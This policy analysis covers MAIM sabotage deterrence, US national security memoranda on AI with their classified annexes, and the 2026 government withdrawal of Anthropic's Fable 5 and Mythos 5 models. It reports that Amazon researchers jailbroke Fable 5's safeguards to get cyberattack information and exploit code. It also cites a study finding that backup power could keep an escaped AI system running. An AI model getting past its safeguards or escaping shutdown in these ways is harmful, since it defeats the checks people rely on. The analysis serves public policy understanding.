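A threat of sabotage can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it, but a rival that learns how the sabotage would work can prevent it. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, explain why this problem affects some weapons more than others. A new tank still works after the enemy has seen it, but a method of disabling missiles through a software flaw may stop working as soon as the enemy finds the flaw. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. After a spy ring told the Soviet Union,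 the United States lost much of this ability and took years to recover some of it.

Green and Long advise governments to consider how unique a secret capability is and how easily the adversary could counter it. Their later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, finds that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they may be able to duplicate it and when the adversary may struggle to respond. Secret access to the cooling controls of a Chinese data centre would be a poor candidate for disclosure, because it is hard to obtain and the target's engineers could close it quickly. A long-range missile would be a much better one. MAIM's most violent threats are therefore the easiest to make public, although the proposal favours relying on milder ones.

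A government could reveal what it can do but not how. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that its stealth aircraft were effective while apparently feeding it false information about the technology. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, also favours revealing an ability and hiding the technical details, but warns that a completely secret weapon may fail because nobody has practised using it in realistic conditions. Software hidden in a rival's data centre would have this weakness, since a realistic test might expose it.

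A small act of secret sabotage could serve as a warning. In *Covert Communication*, Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue that states can convey their intentions through covert action. Their examples include President Richard Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia and American and Soviet interventions in Angola and Afghanistan. According to O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, they give three reasons why a rival might take such a signal seriously: the government sending it has spent money it cannot recover, risked escalation, and accepted political danger at home.

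O'Rourke finds their case persuasive overall but points out that open action usually costs more and is riskier, so a rival might conclude that a government acting secretly lacks the will to go further. She also asks how the target would know that anyone was sending a message.

Sabotage can serve as a warning only if the target recognises it, which is a particular problem with AI because a spoiled training run can look like an ordinary fault. Stuxnet's makers wanted Iran to blame its own engineers, which helped the operation last but would have made it useless as a warning. Saboteurs who want to send a warning have to make the damage recognisable as sabotage or privately explain it afterwards. Either would prompt the target to look for the weakness they had used.

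Secrecy also limits who can judge whether the threat is real. Green and Long explain that even the few officials who can see all the Defense Department's secret programmes may not have access to those of the intelligence agencies. Participants in classified war games sometimes have to trust that a secret weapon works, and one American war-gamer called such weapons "magic pixie dust". Legislators debating MAIM would often have to trust that the sabotage threat is real.

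### Could sabotage stop a determined country?

MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project, since developers can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy. Attackers would also struggle to reach enough of the hardware, which may be varied and spread across many sites. In war games that MIRI describes, the teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but didn't stop them. MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small.

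In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats an objection that he and two colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, made in 2025. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Cutting the electricity might not be enough either. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a study of how American authorities could stop an escaped AI system at home, reports that backup power kept data centres running in two recent events after they lost their grid connections. It concludes that officials could not cut the system's power both quickly and lawfully. A foreign attacker could ignore American law but would still have to find the right machines and deal with their backup power.

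Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced AI projects still depend on huge data centres and a fragile supply of chips. Protecting them would take time and money that a country could otherwise spend on research. They also argue that MAIM would be useful even if a rival pressed on, because the threat could slow it down and steer it towards safer methods. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage, but in making it they give up the stronger claim that no country would dare to try.

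The threat of sabotage may become a weaker deterrent as AI projects improve their security. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which it calls "a dangerously unstable situation".

RAND researchers asked why a country would give in to the threat, since abandoning its AI programme would leave it about as badly off as losing the programme in an attack. This objection is strong if the threat covers all advanced AI, but weaker if it covers only fully automated research, because the country could then keep its data centres and most of the economic benefits.

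### Would MAIM make war more likely?

In their 2025 essay, which Mazarr quotes, the RAND researchers feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each country would watch the other so anxiously that it misread its actions. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information and sudden breakthroughs could cause a war, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They think frightened governments would consider sabotage anyway, and that agreed steps would be safer than improvised ones.

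Their answer depends on what governments would do without MAIM. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither the United States nor China "seems to be thinking this way". He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no country faces one decisive moment. If he is right, announcing MAIM could make both governments more suspicious. But if such a moment does come, they could face it without having discussed what either would tolerate.

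Wildeford doubts the scheme in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja report that he and Delaney questioned whether either country could gain a decisive advantage when the two were only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn such a short lead into an overwhelming one.

Delaney later broke the prediction behind MAIM into three parts. For simplicity, he assumed that the United States was ahead and China was considering sabotage:

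- He put the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence at about 70%.
- If so, he saw about a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months.
- If both happened, he saw about a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying these figures gives about 25%. They are one researcher's judgments, but his choice of roles is important. While the United States leads, American laboratories are the likelier targets, and China would base a decision to attack on its own estimate, which no opposition party or independent court could question.

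RAND researchers have proposed alternatives to MAIM. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States to spread out and protect its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want AI infrastructure that can withstand disruption. Both plans conflict with MAIM, which depends on projects remaining vulnerable. Mazarr's plan would still need good intelligence about Chinese AI, but a mistaken estimate would be more likely to waste money than to start a war.

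### Who would make the threat?

An American president could announce a MAIM policy without a covert-action finding or a vote in Congress. But a standing threat would put pressure on later presidents, who might have to choose between attacking on weak evidence and appearing to bluff. Congress therefore has good reason to debate the policy before a president announces it.

A president would find it hard to carry out the mutual part of MAIM in secret. American companies would also have to avoid recursion, and might have to admit inspectors. For those who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence, Delaney suggests building data centres far from important military and civilian sites, and not giving them the highest level of cybersecurity. Companies would notice if officials asked for this, and many would object, since weaker security would also help thieves copy their models. A secret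 version of MAIM would therefore probably include the threats against rivals without the limits on American companies.

Congress could debate a published doctrine without learning any target or method. MIRI's own example of deterrence is the American policy on Taiwan, which deliberately leaves unclear whether the United States would fight to defend the island. People argue openly about that policy although the war plans are secret. A doctrine on AI sabotage could cover:

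- the kind of project that would provoke a response;
- the strength of evidence required for each step, from spying to bombing;
- the people who must review the estimate before the president acts;
- the point at which Congress must hear about it;
- the targets that are always off limits, such as power stations that supply hospitals.

Publishing an exact standard of evidence would be somewhat risky, because a rival could try to create just enough doubt to stay below it. Officials could show the threshold only to the intelligence committees and publish the rest of the standard. They could also publish how often past alarms about foreign AI had proved correct, without describing the sources. Voters would need information like this to judge whether the agencies were accurate enough for MAIM to be safe.

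The Center for AI Safety has urged policymakers to "put this strategy into action". As of December 2026, no government appears to have adopted MAIM, although one could have threatened sabotage privately.

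## National security directives on AI and their classified annexes, 2024 to 2026

A president could adopt MAIM, or any other policy on foreign AI, in a national security memorandum and keep all or part of it secret. Such a memorandum is a written order to the departments that handle defence, intelligence and foreign affairs. Two published memoranda deal mainly with AI. President Joe Biden issued NSM-25, with a classified annex, in October 2024. President Donald Trump replaced it with NSPM-11 in June 2026 and also promised a classified annex.

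### What a directive can and cannot do

Presidents have issued national security directives under various names since the early Cold War. The directives need no vote in Congress because the Constitution puts the president in charge of the executive branch, and the president can fire senior officials who disobey. In 2000 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that a presidential directive has the same legal force as an executive order and remains in force under later presidents until one revokes it. NSM-25 stayed in force for more than 16 months after Biden left office.

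Executive orders normally appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The law does not require publication of orders that bind only federal agencies and their staff, and presidents have long treated national security directives as exempt. Presidents can also classify all or part of a directive.

A classified annex can set intelligence priorities, give agencies tasks and deadlines, or set rules for how analysts use AI. Like a public order, it cannot override a law or authorize spending money that Congress has withheld. If an annex directed the CIA to sabotage a Chinese laboratory, the president would still have to sign a finding and notify Congress. Officials cannot lawfully punish a company for breaking a rule they never published or showed to the company, but they can write the rule into a contract.

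Congress can overturn a directive that it knows about. In 1984 President Ronald Reagan signed NSDD-145, which gave the NSA a leading role in protecting government computers, including civilian ones that held sensitive but unclassified information. Congress objected and, in the Computer Security Act of 1987, gave responsibility for those civilian systems to the National Bureau of Standards.

### Who tested models under NSM-25

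In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the full title of NSM-25, Biden divided the testing of frontier models among three bodies:

- The AI Safety Institute, the civilian body in the Commerce Department that became CAISI in 2025, led voluntary, unclassified tests before public release. These covered hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and models' ability to act harmfully on their own. The institute had 180 days to try to test at least two models.
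- The NSA had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of how far a misused model could speed up cyberattacks.
- The Energy Department, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, tested models for nuclear and radiological dangers. It had to complete its initial evaluations of a model within 30 days of receiving it.

The agencies had to share their results with the institute within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. If an agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would normally tell the developer, so a company could deal with a civilian body even when the finding came from the NSA. Under Executive Order 14409, by contrast, the NSA's director decides which models exceed the secret threshold for hacking ability.

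### The public framework

On the same day, the White House published a companion framework on how national security agencies could use AI. It banned some uses outright. For example, agencies could not remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Other uses, including some uses of facial recognition and decisions about asylum, counted as "high impact" and required safeguards such as testing, human oversight and checks on data quality.

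An agency's chief AI officer could waive the safeguards if they "would create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", among other grounds. The officer could not delegate this power and had to review every waiver annually. Agencies had to report waivers to the national security adviser and publish the total number.

Biden's officials argued that the limits would speed up the use of AI. One told reporters that agencies experiment less when they don't know what is allowed, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Biden signs first national security memorandum focused on AI* (2024). This is plausible, since a cautious official gains little by trying something that may be illegal.

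Several experts told Just Security that too much of the oversight was internal. Ashley Deeks, the law professor who coined "double black box", noted that agencies had to report to the president and the national security adviser but not to Congress. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, thought most of the bans were very narrow. Agencies could not use AI to target people "solely" because they had exercised a constitutional right, but an agency can usually cite another reason.

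### What is known about Biden's annex

Biden described the subject of NSM-25's annex in one sentence, writing that it covered "additional sensitive national security issues, including countering adversary use of AI" that endangers the United States. Officials told reporters that the annex mainly concerned threats from adversaries, according to Axios' *White House lays out AI national security guidance* (2024). The words "including" and "mainly" suggest that the annex may also cover other subjects.

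A later passage shows that the annex contained orders as well as background. Biden told the intelligence director and the heads of six other bodies to report to him each year on how they had carried out their tasks, including any in the annex. The first reports were due in July 2025, when Trump was president. NSM-25 did not require anyone to publish them, and nothing more about the annex's contents appears to have become public.

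The case for secrecy is strong for instructions about adversaries but weaker for rules about what agencies may do to Americans. An annex could create an exception to the public text or define one of its terms without readers knowing. No evidence suggests that Biden's annex did this, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

### What Trump changed

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which would include the framework. Trump also gave officials 90 days to write a new policy on how national security agencies use AI.

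Biden had publicly asked for a review of whether intelligence priorities helped to identify foreign threats to American AI, such as theft. The Record reported in 2024 that his memorandum, NSM-25, also directed agencies to track and counter adversaries' development of AI, and some of those instructions may have been in the classified annex. Trump's order in NSPM-11 to give priority to foreign AI itself may therefore have shifted intelligence collection from defence to offence, or it may only have changed what the White House acknowledges about that collection.

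Trump did not limit the new priority to adversaries. It includes foreign policies on AI, so an ally's law restricting American AI companies could arguably fall under it.

Trump wanted partnerships with AI companies by early October. Officials could use them to help companies vet staff and protect data centres, share warnings about foreign spies, and run joint exercises in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The companies need this help, since few can defend themselves alone against a foreign intelligence service. But a laboratory that relies on the NSA for warnings may hesitate to dispute the agency's judgment of its models.

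By the same deadline, defence and intelligence officials had to submit standard methods for testing AI systems used in national security. The White House would review these before publication "where appropriate", so some may stay secret. Under Biden's NSM-25, agencies already evaluated the AI systems they planned to use themselves, while the civilian institute tested models that companies planned to release to the public. Trump dealt with those public releases separately, in Executive Order 14409, signed three days before the memo. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, therefore overstates the contrast when he writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that Trump brought testing in-house after Biden had sent it through a civilian standards body.

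### The rule against switching off AI systems

NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions for up to a year.

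Former officials quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* had no doubt that a dispute with Anthropic led to these rules. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's model Claude for "all lawful purposes," but Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the model's use in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld one version of the designation.

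The government has a strong argument for the rule. A company that switched off a system during a battle could get soldiers killed, and nobody elected its executives. But a supplier that can refuse a use is also one of the few outsiders able to stop something an agency does in secret. Nguyen points out that the dispute did not settle who decides which uses are lawful, and he thinks Congress should legislate the limits.

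The rule may also be weaker than it looks. Jessica Tillipman, a government contracts specialist, told Breaking Defense that officials would have to implement it contract by contract, and that she was waiting to see the wording of the clauses.

### The missing annex

NSPM-11 set a deadline of 3 September 2026 for the classified annex. The White House wrote only that the annex would "address sensitive national security issues", so the public knows even less about it than about Biden's annex. As of early December, the White House does not appear to have announced issuing it. Officials may have missed the deadline, or they may have met it without an announcement, which NSPM-11 does not require.

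Trump rescinded NSM-25 immediately, and its annex presumably lapsed with it. Unless other secret orders replaced the annex, agencies may have had no current presidential instructions on countering foreign AI over the summer.

| Question | NSM-25 (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | President; senior National Security Council officials approve the framework; chief AI officers grant waivers | President; defence secretary, intelligence director and other agency heads, who can also grant contract exceptions |
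| Who must be told? | President and national security adviser, including about work under the annex; the public learns the number of waivers | White House science and national security advisers, about contract exceptions; other reporting depends on the new policy |
| Who can stop it? | President and agency heads; Congress by law or by denying money | The same, but companies must not be able to switch off systems that forces depend on |
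| Who finds out later? | Inspectors general and agencies' privacy officials; Congress if it asks | Inspectors general; Congress if it asks; the public sees test methods only "where appropriate" |

Neither memorandum requires a report to Congress. Both contain a standard clause stating that they create no rights anyone can enforce in court, so if an agency broke the ban on unlawful surveillance in Trump's memorandum, the victim would have to sue under the Constitution or a statute.

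### The case for NSPM-11 and the objections

In a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the Trump administration argued that NSM-25 had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and made them dangerously dependent on single suppliers. It also presented accountability as a chain of command that runs from voters through the president to commanders and agency heads.

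The charge about suppliers is only partly fair. In NSM-25, Biden had ordered officials to simplify purchasing so that the government could use a wide range of AI systems. But Claude was the first commercial large language model approved for classified networks, and the dispute showed the risk of relying on it.

The chain-of-command argument has some force, because an elected president should be able to direct the agencies. But it works only if voters can learn what the agencies did. Bovens's definition of accountability also requires that someone be able to question the agencies, and a general who reports only to superiors in the same secret programme may never have to answer an outsider's questions.

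The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Trump had not replaced the framework's bans and safeguards. Whether this objection holds depends on the policy due within 90 days, which could include replacements. EPIC also objected that Trump had referred to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although the Constitution also protects noncitizens in the United States.

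Others saw less of a break. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change". In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) even reads the June directives as a turn towards caution, citing the testing requirements and the ban on unlawful surveillance. The testing requirements could matter a good deal, but the surveillance ban adds little because it forbids only what is already unlawful or unauthorised.

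### Who can read a secret annex

No general law requires the president to send Congress a directive or its annex. The intelligence committees have a right to be kept informed about intelligence activities, so they can demand a briefing on what an annex requires the agencies to do, but the White House can claim executive privilege and withhold the text. By contrast, all House members can read the classified annex to the annual intelligence bill, under security rules.

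Congress has had to legislate before to gain access to classified directives. In 2018 Trump signed NSPM-13, a classified memorandum on military cyber operations. Senior members of both parties on the House Armed Services Committee asked for a copy, but the White House withheld it. Congress then used the defence law for 2020 to require the president to let the defence committees' representatives read such memoranda. It could pass a similar requirement for the AI annex.

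A week after Trump signed NSPM-11, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about its order to rapidly update the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons. He asked for answers to six questions by 26 June, according to his office. Hegseth had no legal duty to reply, because only Congress or its committees, not individual legislators, can compel testimony.

A federal appeals court ruled in 1996 that the Freedom of Information Act does not cover the National Security Council, so members of the public request directives from agencies that received copies. In 2009 EPIC asked the NSA for NSPD-54, President George W. Bush's secret directive on cybersecurity. A judge ruled in 2013 that the NSA's copy was not an agency record, because the White House had kept control of it. EPIC appealed, and the NSA released most of the text in June 2014.

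Unclassified directives are easier to obtain. In December 2013 another judge ordered the release of President Barack Obama's directive on development aid, which the government had withheld as a confidential presidential communication. She criticised the government for in effect governing by "secret law". Her reasoning would not help much with a classified annex, because the act has a separate exemption for properly classified information and judges usually defer to officials on what qualifies. The public could read Obama's classified directive on cyberattacks, PPD-20, only because Edward Snowden leaked it in 2013.

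AI may make agencies more reluctant to release redacted documents. In NSM-25, Biden told agencies deciding what to declassify to consider that AI systems can extract hidden information from redacted text. The danger is real, but releasing the annex's date, its length and the names of the agencies it binds would give an AI system little from which to infer the rest.

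## A classified test and a withdrawn model, April to September 2026

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company would not release it to the public. It had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, one of them 27 years old, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026). Anthropic gave the model to about 40 organisations so that they could repair their own systems before hackers had a comparable model, but named only 12 of them. The NSA was also using it, according to two unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop*.

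The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which had been trying since February to cut Anthropic off as a security risk. By August the agency was using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks. It was also evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to New York Times reporting relayed in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. This gave the NSA experience few other testers could match, but it also meant the agency had its own uses for the models it had to judge.

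In May, spy agencies and the Commerce Department still disagreed about who should judge AI models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026).

### What the June order provides

President Donald Trump gave the NSA the decisive role in section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June. The text in the Federal Register sets up three steps:

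1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark. This is a set of tests of how well AI models can hack. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting CISA and White House advisers. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how its model did.
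3. Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". They can also help to choose those partners.

Under the third step of Trump's order, government testers could start 30 days before a company gives a model to any outsider, but many reports said 30 days before public release. Suppose a company plans to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November. Under the order, testers could start on 1 September. Under the reported version, they could start in October, when the banks already had the model. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing in May, and his adviser David Sacks said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying releases, according to Breaking Defense.

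Trump also wrote that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. But Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute pointed out that only the sharing of models is voluntary: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The order attaches no penalty to the label, but provides no way to appeal against it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies ways the arrangement could fail. Major developers might refuse to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the dangers. Government systems holding details of so many unreleased models would also attract spies.

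### The civilian testers stop publishing

Under the order, the Commerce Department is only consulted, although its testing body, CAISI, already worked with the leading laboratories. A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried it out. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that the Journal relied on unnamed sources.

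Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". In his *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and wanted the agency to work with CAISI. He also pointed out that CAISI had publicly compared Chinese models with American ones and had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

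Budd's division of labour makes sense because CAISI's results for a model already on sale reveal little that a hacker couldn't discover by using it. If CAISI doesn't publish them, the public has to rely on the developers, foreign testers and whatever the NSA chooses to release.

### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners, to use in defending computer systems.

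Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials that his company's researchers had got Fable 5 to give restricted information about cyberattacks. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, uses several news reports to reconstruct what happened next. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in calls with officials that the researchers had found only a narrow jailbreak, or way past the safeguards. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company was given 90 minutes to withdraw the model.

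At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

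Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law whose process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argued that recalling a product over a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every developer.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that one company needs a licence to export something. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not have to. S&P Global (2026) reported that licence applications usually involve the State, Defense and Energy departments. The public learned of the order only because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg published the letter four days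 later.

The legal basis for the order was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to nearly all foreigners. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but this normally applies to things like source code, and a Fable user sees only the model's answers. The government could reply that a rival can use enough of those answers to train a copy of the model. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June.

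The order of 2 June did not authorise licensing, but ten days later the Commerce Department required a licence under another law. In July, Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. A developer deciding whether to volunteer would have to take that into account.

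### Four explanations

People involved gave different reasons for the directive:

- **Anthropic** said officials had given it only spoken evidence of a narrow jailbreak. In its view, the jailbreak exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find.
- **David Sacks** said a trusted partner had found a serious jailbreak, the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. He said officials then acted reluctantly and denied any link to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.
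- **An unnamed source** told Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that officials also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this.
- **Jeffrey Kessler** told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When pressed, he said such assessments were CAISI's job.

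In both of the first two accounts, officials told Amodei about a jailbreak and he thought it unimportant. The accounts differ on how dangerous the jailbreak was, which can be tested.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged that Amazon's researchers had once got the model to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's first statement had mentioned only finding flaws. The paper also reported that every other model the company tested could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outsiders gave it some support. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, reviewed the research and found "no unique capabilities" that justified such a reaction, according to TechSpot. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders asked the government to lift the directive.

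The government has not published an evaluation that contradicts them, so the public evidence suggests that the jailbreak was minor. The suspicion about China would be a better reason for urgency. Officials withheld this suspicion, the most important fact if true, even from the company that could have searched its own records for the intruder. If the suspicion was false, nobody outside the government had a chance to correct it.

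The NSA's role in the decision is also unclear. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, writes that NSA reviewers were among those who had raised concerns, but the other accounts don't mention them. The directive came from a civilian department, whose officials were as secretive about their reasons as an intelligence agency might have been.

### How access returned

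On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for its own foreign staff and for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

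He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious use to the government. Lutnick could bring the licence requirement back if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but refused more harmless requests from programmers. The company wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, the reason for withdrawing the model is less clear. CAISI might have had a good explanation, but the public heard its opinion only through Anthropic.

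The shutdown also hurt the government's own security work. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One. So did Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that Washington had made Anthropic cut off allied governments' access, which NSPM-11 forbids any company to do to American forces.

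### "Not in weeks but in hours"

On 11 June, the day before the directive, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that the model had got into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command. Warner was arguing that the government should test powerful models before release, whether or not their developers agreed.

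*The Economist* quoted him accurately, but social media users misreported the remark as the NSA confirming a breach, when intelligence agencies had used Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own networks. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, thought the result must have depended on other tools and very particular conditions. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* quotes him as saying "it was a mistake not to have added caveats".

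On 23 June an unnamed official gave the Associated Press a more modest version, which appears in KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. Other defences can still stop an attacker who has found a vulnerability.

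The correction doesn't settle what happened. The official said that finding a flaw quickly is not the same as breaking in, but did not say that Mythos had failed to break in. Rudd may have told Warner about a later stage of the test, Warner may have misremembered, or the official may have wanted to calm people down. The NSA declined to comment. TechSpot wrote that Warner's remark had become the most cited explanation for the directive, even though officials had cited the jailbreak.

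Officials could have prevented much of this confusion by disclosing a few facts about the test, such as whether people helped the model, whether it started inside the network and what counted as breaking in. None of these facts would have identified a particular weakness. Without them, the public had to choose between a senator's memory of a private conversation and an anonymous official's account.

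### Finished but unpublished

The voluntary framework was due by 1 August. Two days later a White House official said it was complete but would not describe its contents. Trump had ordered the benchmark to be classified, but not the framework. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes the official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

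Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of the framework's contents, based on accounts from people briefed at a White House meeting on 4 August. The framework covered closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define the last two criteria. During a 30-day review, the company would limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a highly secure environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. Various officials, rather than a single office, would take part in the review. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for public release, so in practice the government might see a model later than the June order allows.

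Open-weight models were excluded. Nobody can recall the copies once such a model is released, which is a practical reason not to restrict it afterwards but also makes testing it beforehand more important. An open model with the same hacking ability as Mythos would be much harder to control.

Companies that weren't invited did not know what was in the framework, and Fortune (2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy about this. Much of the industry still did not know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were. The choice of partners matters commercially because a security company with early access to a powerful model can offer customers protection that its competitors cannot. If officials choose partners in private, nobody else can tell whether they chose for security reasons or as a favour.

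In September, sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that companies still didn't know how to approach the government, who would review their models or how to define a covered model. One source described the official definition as roughly "you know what I mean". The framework also had no standard for reporting serious incidents to the public.

The NSA wanted more than the framework offered. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August, "We want access to all the models." He did not say which companies had agreed or whether any had shared an unreleased model. Defense One notes that "access" could mean using a company's ordinary service, running a copy on government computers or testing a model against classified networks. Kosiba said people would always check that the NSA's use of AI was legal.

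An agency that wants access to every model has a reason to set the threshold low, since developers of models labeled "covered" are invited to hand them over early. There is no evidence that the NSA has done this, but because the threshold is secret, neither an outsider nor a company that saw only its own result could tell if it had.

### Two courts and one supplier

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives some idea of how judges might treat secret decisions about AI. After Anthropic refused its contract terms, the Pentagon formally declared the company a supply-chain risk in March under two laws, each of which led to a separate court case.

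A federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend one of the designations. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed limited financial harm to one company against "judicial management of how, and through whom" the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict". At a hearing in May, government lawyers argued that Anthropic might cut off its technology because of the company's "ideological" views. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that officials were at the same time working out how to adopt Mythos.

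On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled against the Pentagon on the other designation. She accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but found that most of its arguments applied equally to other companies' models. That left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic, which officials had based partly on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", according to the ruling (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for its criticism and had not given it a fair chance to respond. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", as quoted by Law&Crime. She permanently blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

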